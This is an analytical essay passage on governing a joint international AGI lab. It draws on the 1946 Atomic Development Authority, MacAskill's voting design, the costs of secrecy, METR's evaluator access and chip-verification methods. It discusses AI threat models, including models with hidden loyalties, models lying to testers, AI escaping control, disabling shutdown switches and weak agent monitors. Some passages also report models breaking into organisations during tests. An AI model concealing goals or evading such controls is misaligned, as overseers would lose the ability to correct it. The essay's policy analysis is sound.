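Whether an institution could escape its members' control depends largely on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the same series as MacAskill's plan, describes an extreme case in which the first AGI project becomes a world government without anyone having set one up. It assumes that developers can make AGI do what they intend. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions and values the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly developed far more capable successors,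 the board would control those too. The successors might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the board to share its power, though it could choose to.

The note calls this concern speculative, and says that progress might slow and competitors might soon catch up. In that case, a joint lab would be a rich and influential agency, which governments know how to control. But the note's comparison of possible developers counts against a joint lab. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding the equipment for making chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside, since it would have more military power and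 fewer adversaries, and might include the whole chip supply chain, so most of the restraint would have to come from its own members.

### The Atomic Development Authority

American officials worked on a similar problem in 1946. They wanted an international body to own the most dangerous technology of the time, so they had to make sure that nobody could gain much by seizing it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

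The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop countries from misusing their own nuclear industries, because peaceful and military work share most of their steps. They wanted the Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, and to run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. Any such mine or plant under national control would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. MAGIC's ban on large training runs elsewhere relies on the same idea.

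Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that the Authority had to know more than anyone else to tell which work was dangerous, since new discoveries might turn a harmless material into a threat. A joint AI lab could make the same argument for building models that it forbids others to build.

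The Authority would have no army. The consultants accepted that any UN guard could be "little more than a token" against the country surrounding a plant, so they relied on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it could.

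*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes a scenario imagined by one of the drafters, in which the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to remove the Authority's international staff and take over its factory. The consultants estimated that such a ruler would need about a year to make enough bombs to matter in a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning to other countries, which could use that year to prepare.

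The consultants wrote less about how to keep the Authority itself under control. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it, roughly as congressional committees oversee US agencies. Its staff would come from many countries, and it would do only the work that security required. The plan also included no international stockpile of finished bombs. The Authority would have had mines, reactors and a few guards, all on the territory of countries with armies, so it could hardly have set itself up as a government.

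A joint AI lab would lack some of these protections. A country that seized it might find a finished model already running, so the others would not have a year to respond. If the model could speed up AI research, the country might extend its lead before they responded. Spreading the sites would preserve the balance only if the other members had enough chips and could still decrypt the same model. Because the lab's staff would have the finished model from the start, the idea that the lab could escape its members' control is less far-fetched than it was for the Authority.

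### Who gives up what first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the proposal before presenting it on June 14, 1946. He wanted any country that broke the rules to be punished without fail, and he wanted the Security Council's permanent members to have no veto over the punishment. Wu writes that Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues thought penalties unworkable. They granted that their own plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was impossible.

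Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could find out what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan, having given up little itself. Henry Wallace, then the American commerce secretary, made a similar criticism. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

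The United States would have released its own secrets gradually. In a letter accompanying the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee described four points at which it might do so:

- During the UN talks, other countries would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
- Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science.
- It would get the industrial know-how when it was ready to take over production.
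- It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it began research on explosives.

The committee thought that even the information released during the talks might let a country that needed five years to build a bomb finish up to a year sooner. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. During the transition, at least some of the plants would remain on American soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down in this period, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

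The consultants had not wanted to write about this schedule. Wu reports that they thought it bad tactics to build distrust of other nations into the plan, but agreed to write the section because somebody else would otherwise have done so. General Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show what position Americans would be in if another country double-crossed them. Vannevar Bush, another member, argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

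The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied to Baruch on June 19 by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would set up a system of control afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each side wanted the other to give up its main protection first. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of the transition.

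Soviet officials also doubted that the Authority would be truly international. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising their delegation, expected any such organisation to be American in practice, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The veto seemed to protect the Soviet Union against this. Acheson and Wallace both thought the argument over the veto missed the point, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

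The commission approved a report based on the American proposals at the end of December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan from being adopted. OSTI calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

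A better plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years after the talks Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise think clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have been enough. The collapse of the talks is therefore poor evidence about how well the Authority, which was never created, would have resisted seizure.

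It is better evidence about what happens when the leading country has to give up its lead. In 1946 the United States could have shared some of its knowledge while keeping its plants as insurance. A country ahead in AI could similarly share its methods early and keep its chips until it trusted the new lab. Its partners would have the same complaint as the Soviet Union, that they were submitting to controls while the leader could still withdraw. Model weights are harder to hand over in stages than a uranium industry, because a single file contains the finished model.

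### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan deals with the leader's reluctance by leaving the United States in charge of most things. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that America's partners would have real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project from day to day. MacAskill considers this necessary to get American agreement. He says that the plan is unfinished, that he does not expect to take it further, and that many of its details are surely wrong.

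Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that obey the limits on training and do not attack members. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies and individuals could also buy some of these shares, but would get no votes.

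A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty.

The founders' separate vote is the main legal restraint on the United States, but the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty. If the shares reserved for non-members carried no votes either, this would happen once companies had bought 12%. The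 draft also omits the shutdown switches and the split key. These omissions are probably mistakes in a rough draft, but hurried negotiators could make the same ones.

Even with the founders' vote restored, the other countries could only block American proposals. With at most 48% of the votes, they could not replace an official whom Washington supported or order any action against the United States. Baruch wanted to stop any great power from vetoing its own punishment, whereas MacAskill would give the strongest member that veto.

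The plan's main safeguards would do more against some kinds of seizure than others:

| Safeguard | Host state takes the site | Faction captures the project | Institution escapes its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds votes, with founders' consent | Soldiers can ignore a vote | Protects major decisions only | Works while staff and models obey the board |
| Data centres in several countries | No host gets all the chips, but the United States could take half | Little help if the same officials run every site | Each host can retake its own site |
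| Shutdown switches | Stop the machines, unless the host has disabled them | Useful only if someone notices in time | Useful until the model can run elsewhere |
| Split key | Protects stored copies better than a running model | Forces a faction to win over several governments | Little help once the model is running |

These safeguards would probably work well against a small host such as New Zealand, because the other members could shut down its data centre and do without it. They would probably work less well against the United States, which would have half the chips and the strongest armed forces of any member. An American government planning a seizure would also have time to find the switches on its territory and work out how to disconnect them. To guard against this, engineers from other member countries would have to maintain the switches and test them regularly.

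Members might also hesitate to use a working shutdown switch. By the time anyone had reason to suspect a seizure, their companies and public services might depend on the project's models, and a mistaken shutdown would be expensive. The founding treaty could help by stating what justifies a shutdown, such as soldiers entering a site or a host refusing to admit foreign staff.

A secret loyalty in the AI might go undetected. MacAskill would require rules against making the AI loyal to a single country or person, but a private company would do the training under contract, and the members would have to find out whether it had complied. Choosing the company is on the list of major decisions, but appointing the people who supervise it is not. A government with 52% of the votes could therefore choose the supervisors, and perhaps use them to hide a breach of the rules. Adding these appointments to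 the list would be an easy improvement.

If the institution stopped obeying, its dependence on host states would become an advantage. The police could enter a data centre and the electricity company could cut its power, unless the models were already capable enough to prevent it. A completely independent site with its own guards and power station would be safer from its host but harder for anyone to stop.

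MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He hopes that a decisive lead would let it slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. But a larger lead would also make it easier for the project to escape government control. MacAskill's interim treaty is meant to let governments design a better arrangement with AGI's help, but by then whoever controlled the project might be strong enough to refuse it.

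### Is a coalition safer than one state or company?

The case for a coalition is strongest when the alternative is one government with sole control of AGI. If that government turned authoritarian, nobody inside the project could stop it, whereas coalition partners with real powers could. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group of them is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

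The voting rule matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has a 5% chance of turning authoritarian over ten years, independently of the others. A purely American project would then carry a 5% risk of authoritarian control. So would the ordinary decisions of Intelsat for AGI, because the United States could make them alone. For a major decision, the United States and at least five other founders would all have to turn authoritarian, which has a less than one in a million chance of happening. The true chance would be much higher, since countries often change in similar ways at the same time, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that a government simply ignores the vote. Still, MacAskill's argument about the middle-ranking leader clearly applies only to decisions that need other founders' consent, because the American leader can make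 all the others alone.

A coalition also has advantages over a single company. *AGI and World Government* argues that corporate boards were never meant to restrain political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the directors. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold that power. The note predicts that a government will take over a private project anyway, probably in haste and without consulting its allies.

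The same note prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country on equal terms. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The survey is weak evidence about what those governments would do, especially in a project where one of them has most of the votes. Governments outside a democratic coalition might also see the project as a plan to rule them, so the note recommends offering them a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

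A coalition looks less attractive when compared with several well-regulated companies. Companies can expose one another's misconduct, and a government can regulate them without running them. In a coalition, the same governments would own and supervise the project. They might protect one another's interests well while leaving their own citizens with little say, particularly if the AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project, but concentration of power is one of his main doubts about whether such a project would be better than well-regulated companies.

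The disagreement depends partly on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. They also expect regulation to limit the race between companies. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely, and that only a monopoly could slow down enough to prevent it, might accept a greater risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge they could be wrong about this.

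They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One way to improve a central project is to give it less to do. It could carry out only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The companies would have some power of their own, and their engineers might notice if a model had a hidden loyalty. The designers of the Atomic Development Authority had a similar aim when they left every activity they considered safe to nations and private firms.

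The project would have to keep sharing its models with the companies even if its leaders wanted to stop. The founding treaty could make ending this access a major decision, so that no single government could cut the companies off. If the companies received the weights themselves, they could keep working even after someone seized the central lab, but each would hold a copy that could be stolen. If they could only adapt the models on the lab's own machines, the weights would be safer, but whoever seized the lab could shut the companies out the same day.

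## What does secrecy cost, and which arrangements need less of it?

Outsiders can expose a captured institution, or a model with a hidden loyalty, only if they know something about what goes on inside the lab. Secrecy that keeps out thieves therefore also protects anyone inside who is misusing the lab or making a serious mistake. How much harm this does depends on what the lab hides and from whom, and some alternatives to a joint lab would need much less secrecy.

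### The case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy concentrates power and makes people more likely to lose control of AGI. He sees a good chance of AGI by 2030 and expects its developers to hide it for months. He guessed that companies at the time typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear public anger, faster competition and a government order to stop.

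A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most advanced models were safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to act on, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo worries most about faults that a model tries to conceal. Once models are more capable than people and have wide access to a company's systems, one such fault could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce several. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals but that the people in charge believe is safe.

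If the models worked as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo doubts that good intentions would restrain them. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution if they gave up control, and might ask their AI how to avoid prosecution. Informing the president would be a weak check too, because a president who had approved the project might treat an employee who exposed its problems as a traitor.

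Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the AI race. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American AGI project anyway, as Stalin learned of the atomic bomb before most of Congress did. He would still keep the weights secret, but he wants companies to publish their models' best internal test scores and a "safety case" explaining why they think they are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case without asking permission, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to models that companies were still using only internally. He estimates that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He is not confident in his argument, and is less confident in these specific policies.

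Openness also helps people who would misuse what they learn. A convincing safety case may have to explain how the developer trained the model, and a few pages can contain an algorithmic secret. If 10,000 researchers had access, a hostile state could try to bribe or impersonate any of them, then use that access to collect the model's answers and train an imitation. Rivals can learn that something is possible even from a test score. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and officials will exaggerate the damage. He says that safety arguments do little to help a rival build faster, and that the rival's spies will probably already know what the model can do.

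His claim about spies depends on labs having poor security. Publishing gives away more when a lab is better protected. If a lab achieved SL5, for example, a rival might not know how far its research had got, and would learn something new from what the lab published.

Kokotajlo was writing about a company working with the American government. In a joint lab, several governments would receive reports, so no single president could suppress the reports. But MAGIC would keep most of its members out of the secret research, and the people who understood its models might be as few as Kokotajlo fears.

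### What compartments do to research

Compartmentalisation also keeps information from people inside the lab. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model sometimes lies to its testers. To find out why, they need to know which answers were rewarded during training, but that information may belong to another team's compartment. The researcher can apply for access and wait, or guess. If two changes by separate teams combined to cause the problem, nobody may have clearance to see both.

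A large staff is more likely to include a traitor and, for the same reason, more likely to include someone who notices a mistake. Suppose each person who reads a result has a 2% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 98% if 200 people read the result, but about 18% if only ten have access. Colleagues with similar training tend to miss the same errors, so the real benefit of 200 readers is smaller, and a few outsiders with different backgrounds may help more than many insiders.

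In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield says secrecy and compartmentalisation helped cause several Cold War panics. American officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and Soviet officials feared falling behind in biological weapons. These beliefs, which few people could check, encouraged both countries to arm faster. Belfield suggests encouraging argument inside secret organisations, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legislators and courts strong oversight powers. He also expects the daily restrictions of a secure site to slow research and drive away staff.

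A recent case at Anthropic shows how outside scrutiny can uncover errors. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. It agreed with the report's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

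The second error was in Anthropic's search for tests in which its models had broken into real organisations. The first search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and then found a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had not spotted the omission, but Anthropic's staff might also have missed it if they had not been preparing records for outsiders.

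### What evaluators saw inside the companies

A lab can also show its secrets to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial of this approach for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their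 reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The most detailed published example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models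 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check the full case for this estimate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. A joint lab would face the same problem, because evidence that its research was speeding up dangerously might also teach others how to speed up theirs.

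The withheld material made METR more worried in at least two cases. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa says the private report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

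The other case was a review of how likely Anthropic's models were to cause serious harm by pursuing the wrong goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers also judged the risk to be low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

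Evaluators have found weaknesses at OpenAI too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

All this access depends on the companies' consent. During the study of research speed, Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR says it might lose future access if it criticises redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that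 also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The treaty behind a joint lab could fix some of these problems. It could give evaluators a right of access that the lab's director could not withdraw, and require that they be paid from a fund the lab did not control. The evaluators could send redacted evidence to a body with the power to compel the lab to answer questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly calls for Congress to demand METR's full findings from Anthropic. Six evaluators would add 0.3% to a cleared staff of 2,000. But they would need access to work in multiple compartments, so each would be a more valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service than an ordinary researcher.

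### Checking facts without seeing the secret

Evaluators reduce the number of outsiders who must see a secret, and technical checks could sometimes reduce it to none. Belfield describes a method proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in 2023, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that is busy with an unreported training run will answer late. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing. If 1% of the chips are secretly training a model, checking just 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. However, a chip may be busy for an innocent reason, and auditors can check only the chips they know about.

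Response times can also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so each extra 1,000 kilometres adds at least 6.7 milliseconds to a round trip. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's identifying key and answers from another machine.

Confirming how a developer trained a model is harder. In Shavit's approach, the developer saves the weights at intervals and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each saved file, a short code that identifies the file without revealing it. The inspectors later choose a few stretches of the training run at random. A computer that both sides trust checks the saved weights against the fingerprints, repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match. AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation,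 so the computer has to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide something within it.

These methods are at very different stages in 2026. Inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters today. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from its response times. AVERI's test of a Google model in a protected enclave showed that two cooperating organisations can examine a model without exchanging secrets, but rival states would want an enclave that neither of them owned. Methods for repeating parts of a frontier training run, and chips that could not start one without several governments' approval, are still mainly research projects. Belfield hoped in 2024 that coming generations of chips would include such controls, but the SL5 draft found in 2026 that current chips lacked even some basic protections.

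Governments also have to accept an instrument, even if it works, and the pass-or-fail devices for sealed nuclear containers never entered regular use. These checks can confirm how much computation went into a model or what it scored on an agreed test, but they can't show that it is safe, because researchers don't yet know which measurements would prove that it has the right goals.

### Six arrangements compared

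The alternatives to a single joint lab differ in what they would have to hide and what they would give up by hiding less.

| Arrangement | What it must hide | From whom | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network of labs | Weights and methods at every site | Outsiders, and perhaps the other labs | Some control over the pace of research |
| Joint body for safety research only | Borrowed models, and safety methods that also make models more capable | Rivals, criminals and some members | Direct control of frontier training |
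| International inspection | Chip records and weaknesses of the sites inspected | Other governments | Shared ownership of the models |
| US-led allied partnership | Weights and methods | China, other outsiders and, in part, the allies | Chinese membership and equal votes |
| Widely owned companies | Weights and methods | Competitors, states and most shareholders | Public ownership and direct control by governments |
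| Halt with no exempt lab | Existing frontier weights, and methods that would make a secret project easier | Anyone who might break the halt | The benefits of stronger models |

**A small network of labs.** In Hausenloy and colleagues' looser version of MAGIC, coordinated labs could try different approaches and check one another's results, and the others could respond if one were captured. Deciding what to share is difficult. If the labs share their methods, a thief needs to get into only the least secure one, but if they don't, they may duplicate work or start to race. They could share test results and safety findings while keeping training methods separate, though each would then have to trust the others' accounts of how fast they were progressing.

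**A joint body for safety research.** A joint institute that trained no frontier models could publish most of its work and would have far less worth stealing. Bucknall and colleagues found that rivals may be able to cooperate on verification and shared protocols, which supports starting with such an institute. But some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, which would belong to companies or governments. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed relied on records and interviews, and METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves. The institute would likewise need the model owners' permission for its most important work, unless a treaty gave it the right to test models on their premises. The institute also could not make any developer slow down.

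**International inspection.** Under Belfield's plan for an international AI agency, inspectors would check that national authorities were enforcing common rules on companies. The agency would begin by testing models and agreeing standards, and would inspect data centres only later. Countries that refused to take part could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

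Inspectors could do much of this work without seeing weights or methods, so the agency would need less secrecy than any arrangement that builds frontier models. The main objection is that the competing projects would continue, each with its own secrets to protect. Visits to data centres could also expose military work, as Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control suggests. A country that can make its own advanced chips would have less to lose by refusing.

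**A US-led allied partnership.** Belfield compares an American-led project that includes allies and companies with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks the allied project best on five of seven measures, including safety, legitimacy and the risk of war. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate.

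He argues for including allies partly because it would reduce secrecy. Governments and companies would want to know what they were paying for, so the project would have to explain its decisions to them. It would also have to tell its members when a large training run was due, and it could reassure rivals by sharing some of that information with them. A surprise attack using AI would be harder to prepare in secret if several governments had to agree to it.

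The leading objection is that more members give spies more ways to get in. Belfield would address this by giving the United States control of the sites and their security, but the allies would then depend on what Washington chose to tell them. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so China would remain outside and have strong reasons to steal the results. His plan therefore needs nearly as much protection from outsiders as MAGIC does, though its members would have less to fear from one another.

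**Widely owned companies.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign states could own large stakes, perhaps up to 20% each, which would give them profits and votes. Bostrom hopes this would make rivals less desperate to win the race or sabotage the leader. He also points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership, and that his model could begin at once because it builds on existing companies and property laws.

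A shareholder can collect dividends without knowing how the product works, so this plan separates the benefits of AI from its secrets more fully than joint government ownership does. The United States already has rules that can limit the information foreign investors receive from defence companies. Bostrom also warns that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would be hard to secure, whereas a company can have foreign owners without hiring foreign staff for its most sensitive work.

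But owning shares would not protect a country from losing access to the best models, because the host government might restrict their sale. Bostrom concedes that rivals might then pursue their own projects even if they owned a large stake. Wide ownership would not guarantee wide control either. In his illustrative share structure, a founder's share carries 1,000 times as many votes as an ordinary one. The companies would still need protection from major states, which they do not have now. Unless regulators required disclosure, a few executives could know far more about the models than shareholders or the public, which is close to the situation Kokotajlo fears.

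A ban on all frontier training would leave no secret project for a government to seize or a faction to capture, and no new weights to guard. Its supporters also think it would be simpler to enforce than a ban that exempts one lab, because any large training run would be a violation and inspectors would not have to decide whether it served an approved purpose.

The halt would still require secrecy. Developers would have to guard their existing models, which would stay valuable for longer because nobody could lawfully train better ones. Through small experiments, researchers might also discover how to train a forbidden model with so little computing power that it could be done in secret. Governments would then have to restrict such research or keep its results from spreading. Restricting it would require monitoring scientists more closely than counting chips does.

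Critics of a halt object that it would delay the medical and economic benefits of stronger models, and that one hidden project could overtake everyone who complied. A halt would need much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed to expose the Soviet Biopreparat programme. That verification would have to work from the first day, before governments had tested the newer methods on one another's data centres.
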